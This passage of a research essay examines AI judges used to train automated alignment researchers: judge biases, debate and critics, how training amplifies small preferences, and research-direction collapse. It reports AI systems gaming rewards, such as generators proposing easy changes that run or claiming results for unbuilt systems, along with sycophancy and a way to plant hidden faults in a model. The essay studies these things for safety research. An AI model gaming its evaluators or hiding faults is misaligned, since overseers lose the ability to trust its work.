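Hiding names may not fully prevent this. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers Howell and colleagues used, until the team reworded the titles and abstracts. Well-known alignment posts have circulated for years, so a judge might recognise their authors from the ideas alone.

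### Text from the judge's own family

A model's preference for its own writing is harder to isolate, because changing which model wrote a text also changes the text. Ye and colleagues compared the score each judge gave its own answers with the scores other judges gave them. Qwen2 rated its own answers 16.1% higher than the other judges did, Claude 3.5 rated its own 7.5% higher, and GPT-4-Turbo rated its own 1.2% higher. ChatGPT rated its own 8.9% lower. A judge that scores all answers generously would also appear to favour its own on this measure, but most models still favoured their own answers after the team adjusted for differences in generosity.

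Panickssery and colleagues (2024) added evidence about why models prefer their own writing. They trained models to recognise their own writing, and the models that became better at recognising it also preferred it more strongly.

In DR Tulu's training, the judges probably had at most a small preference for text from their own model family, since replacing the GPT judges with Qwen3-8B changed the results little. But both sets of judges were related to DR Tulu, which was trained from Qwen3-8B and learned to write largely from GPT-5's examples.

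### What AI reviewers criticise

Judges may also examine different parts of a paper than experts do. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, asked four recent GPT and Claude models for conference-style reviews and traced each criticism to a section of the paper. For submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, an average of 62.0% of the models' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews written for the same conference between 2020 and 2023. The share for the older GPT-5 was below 30%, so this appears to be a tendency of newer models.

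This comparison is between different papers, and it doesn't show that the criticisms were wrong. Appendices often contain data that undermine a claim in the main text, so a reviewer that reads them closely could be more useful for alignment research than one that skips them. More worryingly, the models almost never criticised the opening pages, where a paper explains its problem and why its approach makes sense, while human reviewers often objected to those parts. In a paper that claims to measure honesty, the most important mistake may be the choice of test, which the authors usually defend in the introduction.

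Researchers could run a controlled test by moving the same passage between the appendix and the main text, or by weakening the justification on the first page without changing the experiments. If weakening the justification didn't lower the score, the judge would be missing a fault that matters.

Human reviews are also becoming a less independent standard. The share of their criticisms that drew on the appendix stayed between about 6% and 10% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues think reviewers are copying points from language models. The timing fits, though they did not check individual reviewers. A developer who uses recent conference reviews as expert feedback could therefore be training on the opinions of other models.

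### What tests with known answers can show

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left in place the evidence that contradicted each one. In one altered abstract, for example, the speed-up was larger than in the results. The two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper. Without that instruction, neither found a reversed trend, such as a statement that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Their scores also did not separate good papers from bad. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the models, reading only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

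Newer judges may do much better, but such tests are still more informative when a judge fails than when it passes. A judge that overlooks a contradiction between an abstract and a table is unlikely to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. But a judge that catches every contradiction might still accept such a conclusion, because no other sentence in the paper conflicts with it.

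Judges also seem less consistent on questions without clear answers. When Ye and colleagues' judges saw the same material twice, they repeated their choice at least 97% of the time on mathematics and science questions, compared with 86–93% on questions drawn from user preferences. Ye and colleagues suggest that biases have more influence when the answers are close in quality. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it because they tested different biases on the two sets of questions. If they are right, results from factual questions will understate how easily a judge's verdict on a contested alignment argument can change.

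In an earlier study, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models contested questions and real web pages that argued for opposite answers. The models mostly sided with pages that were closely relevant to the question, and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone, which people consider important. The study doesn't show which side the models should have taken.

Testers can learn something about a judge by making an argument worse on purpose. The judge should usually prefer the original to the altered version, which Leike calls a "tamper", even if the tester doesn't know how good the original was. Carlsmith suggests inserting subtle flaws into philosophical arguments and checking who can find them. This would test a judge's reasoning without anyone having to settle the philosophical question. Leike warns that natural-looking flaws are hard to produce, and a judge might learn to recognise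 the tester's kind of mistake without getting better at finding others.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

These weaknesses would matter less if people could reliably correct the judges. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that they often can, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the work takes.

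His evidence from research comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepted a quarter of papers at random, the two would agree

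0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the time. On that assumption, the real committees covered about 39% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. There was a real signal, as Leike says, but a noisy one.

The essay qualifies this principle, acknowledging that the evidence does not prove alignment research is easier to evaluate and that researchers largely disagree about whether any particular piece of conceptual work is progress. It adds that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. For example, someone could plant a hidden fault in a model by controlling only the randomness used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code.

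Bowkis and colleagues object that human judgment is systematically wrong on some tasks, so approval does not show that the work is correct. Agreement between reviewers doesn't answer this objection, because reviewers can share the same error. For example, two committees of nineteenth-century physicists would probably have agreed that the aether existed. Bowkis and colleagues add that future alignment arguments may rest on concepts people cannot follow, in which case people could find an argument harder to check than the AI found it to produce.

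Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, so human research would have the same problem. But a wrong solution can also convince people. Carlsmith also notes that readers of human research usually know something about how it was made, such as whether a colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They have less of this evidence about an AI.

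Leike's claim is therefore strongest for empirical work, where a later experiment can expose a reviewer's mistake. People may judge conceptual work faster than they can write it and still make the same mistake in both tasks.

### Debate, critics and panels of judges

Several methods aim to make judging easier. One is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Training rewards the winner, which encourages each model to expose the other's errors. Proponents hope that false claims will be harder to defend than to refute.

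Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were 88% accurate after a debate and 60% accurate without one, while language-model judges were 76% accurate after a debate and 48% accurate without one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks and found that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate also did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed otherwise.

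This difference matters for alignment, where the judge can usually read the same papers as the debaters and the hard part is deciding what the papers imply. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied a situation closer to this one. People assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after a debate than after advice from one model. But the public disputes these claims more than experts do, so the researchers had accepted answers to score against.

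A trained critic is a model that points out flaws for the judge to check. In the experiments that Leike described in 2024, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them. A model trained to find such bugs missed far fewer of them than it had before training, but it had practised on the same kind of bug. When people used the critic to decide whether ordinary model-written code was correct, their average accuracy rose, but by too little to rule out chance. Finding more faults does not always lead to better decisions, as the AI reviewer of the agents' rejected papers also showed.

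In another experiment from the same talk, a team trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly, a second to produce wrong solutions that looked right, and a small third model to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became more accurate at spotting wrong solutions. When the team rewarded only correct answers, people became less accurate. However, the model that wrote easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it was capable of solving. The method also needed correct answers to train on, which open alignment questions do not have.

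Developers can also combine several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). In Alharbi's experiment, one model found 20–36% of the altered numbers and the other only 1–3%, so together they would find more than the weaker one alone. But both missed all the reversed trends in ordinary reviews, so combining their verdicts would not have helped there. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models both neglected opening pages, so a panel of the two would not correct that error.

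In that experiment, Alharbi also gave pairs of reviews and the full paper to another model acting as editor. It matched the conference's decision 60.6% of the time, only as often as a rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6.

### When the parts also need judgment

Debate and similar methods reduce a hard question to smaller ones. On the invented question about admitting uncertainty, two debaters might agree on what every study measured and disagree only about whether saying "I'm not sure" to a trivia question is the same habit as reporting an unfinished program. That would be the crux, but the judge would still have to settle it, and experts might disagree about it as much as about the original question.

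Another sub-question of this kind is what a test on a deliberately flawed model shows about a real one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the main proposals assume one person can answer each sub-question correctly. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowdworkers could assess new work in string theory, however finely the work was divided and however many debates they heard. He is more hopeful about assessing research at the level of today's best experts, which is all the first automated alignment researchers would need to produce.

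Dividing a question can still help if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Even when it is, someone must combine the answers, which may share an assumption that no debater had a reason to challenge.

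## Would training against judges amplify fashionable views on alignment?

Debate, critics and panels can make a judge more accurate, but they won't remove all its preferences, and training against the judge can turn a slight preference into a strong one. This is a particular worry for fashionable views, meaning views more widely held than their evidence warrants. A fashionable view may still be true, and a popular view with good evidence is not fashionable in this sense.

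Showing that an alignment view is fashionable requires knowing both how many researchers hold it and how strongly the evidence supports it. A survey can establish the first, but experts usually disagree about the second. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of an assumption that many safety papers might share, the "persona selection model", which is roughly the idea that an AI assistant behaves like a character the model has learned to play. If most alignment researchers accepted that idea, critics could call it fashionable and supporters could call it well established, and a survey would not show who was right. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment research could at any given time be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and that researchers might be unable to tell which.

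### How a small preference grows

Developers often limit how far training can move a model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the trained model departs from the starting one, and a number b sets its strength. Suppose that reports on a disputed question support either view A or view B, and that both views are equally sound. Let q be the share of the starting model's reports that support A, p the share after training, and r_A and r_B the judge's scores for reports on each side. Training then aims to maximise

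p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − b·[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the ideal trained policy:

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r_A − r_B)/b)

With more than two outputs, the same reasoning multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/b) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

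If each view starts at 50% and the judge scores reports that favor view A 0.05 higher, view A reaches 62% with b = 0.1 and 92% with b = 0.02. The table shows results for other starting points.

| Penalty strength b | A starts at 30% | A starts at 50% | A starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 62% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The effect can be larger when the reward comes from votes. Developers usually fit a reward model to pairwise choices so that the gap between two scores equals the log odds that judges prefer one output to the other. If judges prefer A 60% of the time, those odds are 1.5, and a model that starts at 50% ends with odds of 1.5 to the power 1/b, where b is the weight of the penalty. With b = 1, the model reproduces the judges' 60% split, but with b = 0.1 it supports A in 98% of reports. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large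 Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case with no penalty, in which the model always produces the output that a 51% majority prefers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training methods amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude when groups of people disagree.

A view can become more common even if its average score is no higher. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), stronger training makes a trait more common when it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose that reports for B always score 0.50, while half the reports for A score 0.45 and half score 0.55. The averages are equal, but with b = 0.02 view A's share rises from 50% to 86%, because the formula increases the share of its high-scoring reports by far more than it reduces the share of its low-scoring ones. A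 test that compares only average scores could miss this.

GRPO adds to the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four attempts support A, four support B, and nothing else affects their scores. Each attempt for A then gets an advantage of about +0.94 and each attempt for B about −0.94, whether the judge's preference is 0.05 or 0.0005. If training continued in this way with b = 0.1, nearly all reports would end up supporting A. Scores normally differ for other reasons, which reduces the preference's effect. But if those other differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, dividing by it turns a preference of 0.05 into 0.25, and with b = 0.1 the ideal policy again supports A in 92% of reports.

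These figures describe where training would end if it ran to completion, and real runs stop earlier. If the judge favours A because A has better evidence, training will strengthen that preference in the same way, so the danger depends on why the judge favours A.

### Training on citation counts

A judge that has learned to predict citations should give higher scores to the kinds of ideas researchers tend to take up, for good reasons or bad. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* and trained an idea generator against it. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper, which first appeared in March 2026.

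The team formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers, matching them by subject and date. One paper in each pair had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Physics accounted for 598,426 of the pairs and computer science for only 75,530. The judge read both titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasoned about them, and earned a reward of 1 for picking the more-cited paper. In testing, an answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the more-cited paper in both orders of presentation. The table shows the results for a judge with 30 billion parameters.

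| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers in the same fields as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations in mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
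| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media mentions | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge was trained only on papers from 2024 or earlier, but what it learned held for later papers and, to a lesser extent, for other fields. Accuracy also rose by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs with similar topics, so the judge had learned more than how to recognise well-known authors or popular subject areas. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so general-purpose models may already capture much of what makes a paper popular.

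Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train models that propose research ideas. These models read highly cited papers from 2025 and wrote titles and abstracts for eight follow-up ideas per paper. The judge compared each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This design can amplify the judge's small preferences in another way. If four ideas rest on view A and four on view B, and the judge always prefers A, however slightly, the A ideas win 79% of their comparisons on average and the B ideas win 21%.

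Three other language models compared ideas from the 30-billion-parameter generator with ideas from the same model before training. By majority vote, the trained generator's ideas won for 81.5% of test papers and 83.0% of test papers from later in the year. But when the generator was trained against the small judge's original model, which had not yet learned from citations, its ideas still won for 73.0% and 70.5%, respectively. The citation data therefore account for only part of the gain.

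The evaluators, like the judge, were asked to predict which idea would get more citations, and nobody carried out the ideas. In one example, the generator proposed a way to make a model explore more widely during reinforcement learning. One evaluator preferred this proposal partly because it was "better-branded", another because researchers adopt and cite methods of that type quickly, and the third partly because it fitted established literature. These are good reasons to expect citations but weak evidence that the method would work.

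Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the untested ideas may not have the impact their evaluators expected. They add that important papers can go uncited for years, that the judge learned mainly from titles and abstracts, and that their controls can't remove every bias in citation data.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that this kind of judge can respond to popular topics or to how an abstract describes its results, because the papers it compares have different goals. They had a language model extract the goal and main idea from 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They trained a reward model to predict how often researchers would cite an idea, given its goal. After they trained an idea generator against this reward model, the share of its ideas that a majority of three GPT models called impactful rose from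 30.7% to 51.7%. One evaluator approved 82% of the trained generator's ideas, and another approved 20%.

The generator may also have learned how successful papers present themselves. In one example from Kale and colleagues, the trained generator named its design and claimed state-of-the-art results for a system nobody had built, while the untrained model did neither.

Neither team used a strong penalty. Kale and colleagues set b to 0.01 when training their generator, and Tong and colleagues set it to 0.001. With b this small, the length of training probably limits the drift more than the penalty does.

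### A community's verdict or its fashions

Tong and colleagues defend citations as a verdict that a community reaches over years of using one another's work. They cite David Hume, who argued that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste. The results on review scores support their view, since reviewers assess a paper by reading it. A count that reflects thousands of researchers' choices also depends less on any one person's preferences than a few expert ratings do.

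Yet the same training made the judge better at predicting online attention, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge does not measure scientific quality. Citations also favour growing lines of work, whatever their merit. Suppose every paper cites ten of the previous year's papers on its own approach. If the number of papers on an approach stays the same each year, each paper collects ten citations on average, however many papers there are. If the number doubles, the previous year's papers collect an average of twenty. Matching papers by subject and date doesn't remove this difference when they take rival approaches to the same subject. A pair with twenty and ten citations would also differ enough to be included in Tong and colleagues' training data. Kale and colleagues likewise warn that citations may reflect popularity, institutional advantage and dominant paradigms.

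A citation count is probably more informative when researchers can test the work they cite. They tend to stop using methods that fail, so the count reflects some experimental evidence. If nobody can test a claim, as with many conceptual claims about future AI systems, the count mostly reflects agreement and attention, and it includes citations from papers that reject the claim. Citations are therefore easier to defend as a reward for empirical alignment research than for conceptual work. A judge trained only on arXiv papers would also learn little about the ideas researchers publish on forums.

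Models could also pass fashions to one another. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) analyses models that each learn from their own preference data while observing the others. When the penalty keeps each model near the average of those it observes, a model's weight in the collective result is its share of the network's attention divided by its temperature, which plays the role of b. A widely observed model with a weak penalty would therefore dominate, whether or not its preferences were well founded.

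### Measuring the drift

None of these experiments trained a model on alignment questions and measured whether its views changed. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence that a generator takes on its judge's preferences. Three language models and two PhD students each rated 2,000 research ideas. For each judge, the team trained a reward model on the ratings and then trained a generator against it. Each language model then compared the generator trained on its own ratings with those trained on the other two models' ratings, using 30 research requests. The models preferred their own generators in all six comparisons, choosing the other one at most 37% of the time. Training can therefore transmit differences between judges, though the study doesn't show which opinions or habits it transmitted.

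A direct test would measure a model's views before and after training. Researchers could collect 100 disputed alignment questions, each with two defensible answers, and keep 50 of them out of training to see whether any drift spreads to them.

1. Sample 200 reports on each question from the starting model, and have people who don't know where the reports came from record which answer each one supports.
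2. Measure the judge's preferences by having it score pairs of reports that use the same evidence, with equal care, to reach opposite conclusions.
3. Train one copy of the model against an ordinary judge, one against a judge that has learned from citations, and one on random rewards. Train a fourth against the ordinary judge with 0.05 added to its score for one answer, chosen at random for each question. Repeat all four with b = 0.1 and b = 0.02.
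4. Sample new reports and calculate the drift, ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)), for each question.

According to the formula, the added preference should contribute a drift of 0.05/b, which is 0.5 when b = 0.1 and 2.5 when b = 0.02. The researchers would have to turn off GRPO's division by the standard deviation, or allow for it. With 200 reports, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 62% should be detectable on a single question. Smaller changes would show up in the average over many questions.

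The model might drift towards an answer because the evidence supports it, so drift alone would not prove that it had picked up a fashion. The researchers would also need questions that were settled after the model's and the judge's knowledge cutoffs, along with the probabilities that experts gave beforehand. If answers to which experts gave 80% on average proved right only 60% of the time, the experts were too confident as a group, even if nobody could say which individual views were fashionable. Training that pushed the model's reports further towards the experts' favoured answers on these questions would amplify that error. Collecting the questions and forecasts would be the hardest part of the experiment, because few alignment questions have been settled so clearly and researchers rarely record such forecasts.

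### Possible remedies

Hiding authors' names is easy and stops a judge from responding to them directly. But Tong and colleagues' judge was not given names, so whatever it learned about popularity came from titles, abstracts and dates. Gu and colleagues went further by having a model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it. One language-model judge chose the generator trained with this step over one trained without it in 45 of 76 comparisons, a difference that chance could explain. With either measure, a judge can still see which view a report supports.

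Averaging the scores of judges with different outlooks helps if they favour opposing views. If one judge scores A higher by 0.05 and another scores B higher by 0.05, the average scores are equal. But if both score A higher, by 0.05 and 0.03, the average difference is 0.04, and with b = 0.02 view A still rises from 50% to 88%.

Choosing judges from different companies may not provide enough variety. In Gu and colleagues' study, a reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Claude Haiku's preferences almost as well as one trained on Haiku's own ratings (90.7% against 91.7%). It predicted the two students' preferences only 60% and 53% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because the reward models for language-model judges received a literature review and those for the students did not. Developers would do better to choose judges who measurably disagree on contested questions, including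 people from rival schools of alignment research. Someone would still have to decide which schools to include, and a balanced panel could cancel out justified preferences as well as unjustified ones.

Scoring arguments separately from conclusions addresses the judge's preference more directly. For example, a trainer could compare each report only with others that reach the same conclusion. A well-argued case for A would then score higher than a badly argued one, while the judge's average preference for A would have no direct effect. But the model would not learn from these scores which conclusion the evidence favours. That seems acceptable for questions that experts can't settle and harmful for those they can. The method also requires a judge that assesses arguments for both views equally well. If the judge misses more flaws in arguments for the popular view, the model will learn to argue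 that side less carefully.

Developers could also prevent a preference from growing without trying to remove it. For questions with no single correct answer, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes choosing the penalty so that the model's outputs match the proportions in which people prefer them. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the penalty into two parts, one that keeps outputs varied and one that keeps them close to the starting model, so developers can adjust each separately. If judges preferred A 60% of the time, a model trained to match them would support A in 60% of its reports instead of 98%. The judges' fashion would keep its existing strength, but developers could stop it from growing without having to identify which views were fashionable.

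## Does a shared judge narrow the range of research directions?

A shared judge can narrow research even if it ranks ideas correctly, because agents that all maximise the same score tend to settle on the top-ranked idea and stop trying others. This is a different problem from bias, where the judge ranks ideas wrongly.

Suppose five agents work on an open alignment problem. Approach A has a 30% chance of working, and each of many other approaches has a 20% chance. A judge that knew this would rightly score A highest, and training would send all five agents to A. If A works either for everyone or for nobody, the team succeeds 30% of the time. If the agents instead try A and four other approaches, with independent outcomes, at least one succeeds with probability

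1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 71%

Training raises the average attempt's chance of success, which is 30% when all the agents choose A and 22% when they spread out, but the team needs only one success.

The comparison reverses if attempts at A succeed or fail independently, perhaps because the hard part is getting the details right. At least one of five attempts at A would then succeed 83% of the time. The harm from narrowing therefore depends on whether agents that share an approach also fail together.

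### How training removes variety, and how to measure it

The range narrows by the same formula that turns a judge's slight preference into a strong one. If ten approaches are equally common at first and the judge scores one 0.05 higher than the rest, that approach's share rises from 10% to 58% with a penalty strength of b = 0.02, and to 94% with b = 0.01. Researchers call this diversity collapse and measure it in several ways.

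| Measure | How it works | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate rate | Counts the share of ideas that repeat another idea | Reworded copies may escape the count |
| Embedding similarity | A model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists shows how alike the texts are | Texts on one topic look alike even if their ideas differ |
| Entropy over method families | A person or model sorts the ideas into families, and the entropy shows how evenly they are spread | The result depends on how finely the families divide the field |

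If pₖ is the share of ideas in family k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Eight equally common families give 3 bits, and a single family gives 0. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of families, so 1.5 bits corresponds to about 2.8 equally common ones.

### Collapse with experiments as the judge

Experimental results don't depend on a language model's taste in ideas, so using them as the reward can show whether narrowing requires a biased judge. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose research ideas. Another language model turned each idea into code, and the reward was based on the measured result, or was 0 if the code failed. In one task, the ideas had to improve the GRPO algorithm for a small model learning mathematics, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the other, they had to improve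 the training of a small language model, and the reward was 1 divided by its validation loss (its error in predicting unseen text) after 25 minutes of training.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the language-model task, but the best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend. On the language-model task, 51 of the first 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, swapping a normalisation layer or averaging saved copies of the model. That number rose to 119 of 128 by the end of training. The model also came to reason much more briefly before proposing each idea.

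The size of the rewards helps to explain this. On the language-model task, the unmodified code had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that matched it earned a reward of about 0.307. The best idea from a separate search in the same paper reached a loss of 3.141, which would have earned about 0.318. Getting an idea to run at the baseline level added about 27 times as much reward as improving it from there to the best known result. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, so the easiest way to raise the average reward was to propose changes that were likely to run. On both tasks, the average reward after training was still below what the unmodified code would have earned.

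Researchers could respond by improving the software that runs the ideas or by changing what training rewards. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses what appears to be this result to test how well models choose follow-up work. Its answer key favours better software, on the grounds that complex ideas can't yet run reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective and was marked wrong. But Si and colleagues suggest both changes, and the reward figures support both, so the question may not have a single right answer.

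The same team also tried evolutionary search, which does not change the model's weights. In each round, the team prompted the model with earlier ideas and their results, and asked for some variations on successful ideas and some entirely new ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%. On the language-model task, it also did better than sampling the same number of ideas without feedback.

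But search can also converge early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a useful simplification of GRPO and reached the 69.4% result in the second round, then spent the remaining rounds on the same finding without improving on it. Claude Opus 4.5's results kept improving for longer.

### Do different models have different ideas?

If models from different companies proposed different ideas, a developer could restore variety by using several. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' responses differ on 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time. They studied more than 70 models and report 25 in detail, with 50 responses from each model to each request. The average embedding similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between responses from different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining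 models may not produce real diversity.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study lacked a suitable comparison for these figures, because it used responses to unrelated requests, which naturally look very different. When they compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20–32% of pairs still exceeded 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, which would show how much similarity is normal.

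Schaeffer and colleagues did find heavy concentration in their own test of 15 models, where 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. The rest included many rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety across topics. This is encouraging because it suggests models can produce other ideas when developers ask for them. But the test prompts were mostly everyday and creative requests, and the results may differ for research proposals.

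Judges may also be less reliable on disputed research ideas, where variety matters most. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people per response and found that language-model judges matched the ratings less well when the raters' preferences differed. People's preferences are likely to differ in the same way over such ideas.

A whole field can also narrow without a shared judge. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that natural scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations, while their fields' collective focus narrows. This resembles the five-agent example, where the best choice for each agent was worse for the team. But the study can't fully establish that AI use caused the pattern, and it notes that working on overlapping topics may help scientists replicate and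 extend results.

### The evidence from automated alignment researchers

The closest evidence for alignment comes from agents that developers prompted but did not train on the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, these agents proposed 1,601 methods for reducing ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents could see each other's results on a leaderboard, so the scores still influenced what they tried next.

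The team sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families. Average entropy stayed near half its maximum and declined slightly, while scores kept rising. How widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. Exploration differed greatly between failures. Agents working on most of the failures settled on one mechanism partway through, while those working on three kept exploring.

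On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The team attributes this kind of convergence to the dominant literature. Some of the narrowing may therefore have begun with the agents' shared literature survey, before they saw any scores.

In two further runs, the agents could train a method only if a language-model judge found it surprising enough. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. The model that filtered the methods was also one of the three that scored novelty, so the increase may be somewhat overstated.

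On the benchmarks, the novel methods matched or beat the ordinary ones. In a separate audit using newly invented conversations, the novel method against power-seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method against sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and only slightly safer than no training. There was only one such run per failure, so chance could explain some of these differences. Requiring novelty also doesn't guarantee variety, because agents that move away from published work may still choose methods similar to each other's.

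Two studies that gave agents different starting points reached different results. One of them, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), describes nine agents working on how to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. Each agent received a deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or reweighting the training data, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The suggestions kept the variety of methods, measured as entropy across eleven method families, from collapsing, and the agents made faster progress and reached a higher final score. Agents without suggestions soon concentrated on a few methods, such as self-training, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

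The study of ten alignment failures found no such benefit when it tested starting ideas on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. It compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea, or five different ideas, with seven runs of each. Entropy started at 1.9 bits with different ideas and 1.5 with a shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 of eight possible families. Neither the shared idea nor the different ideas improved the scores.

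The earlier result could be partly luck, since it came from one team per condition. The guidance also differed, since the April agents received vague directions while the jailbreak agents had to start by implementing a specific proposal. During development, Wen and colleagues found that giving agents a pool of specific ideas worked much worse than vague directions. Another difference is that jailbreak defences have an established literature, while existing methods had done poorly on the April problem. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

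### When variety is worth paying for

A narrower range of directions probably matters little when agents are improving a reliable benchmark and can test ideas quickly. In the study of ten alignment failures, scores reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of a run, and agents sometimes switched methods when another performed better. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might even make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. But more experiments help only if someone can recognise the successful idea afterwards. Agents can't correct a poor early choice as easily when an experiment takes months or no measurement can settle the question.

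Variety also makes evidence more informative. In the earlier example, ten safety tests with a 10% chance of a shared flaw favour safety by only about 10 to 1. If five tests instead use one method and five use another, and each method has an independent 10% chance of a flaw, each group favours safety by about 7.8 to 1, and together they favour it by about 61 to 1. A judge that steers every agent to the same test design would lose this benefit, even if that design were the best one.

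One remedy is to reward diversity, which Si and colleagues tried by subtracting a penalty for sharing words with the previous batch of ideas. Similarity stayed steady, but the average reward rose no faster than before, and they stopped the run early. They tried this only on the mathematics task, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have prevented the collapse they measured on the language-model task. An agent could also avoid the penalty by rewording the same idea.

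A developer could instead reward each idea by how much the group's best score would fall without it. If two agents proposed the same winning idea, neither would receive a reward, which would discourage copying. This seems promising when the scores come from repeatable experiments, but riskier when they come from a language-model judge. The highest score in a large group often overstates the idea's quality, so training could reward the ideas that the judge overrates most.

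Several judges reduce narrowing only if developers keep their scores separate. Averaging the scores can reduce bias, but it still leaves one top-ranked idea for every agent to pursue. Training different agents against judges that disagree could preserve variety, since Gu and colleagues found that idea generators take on their own judge's preferences.

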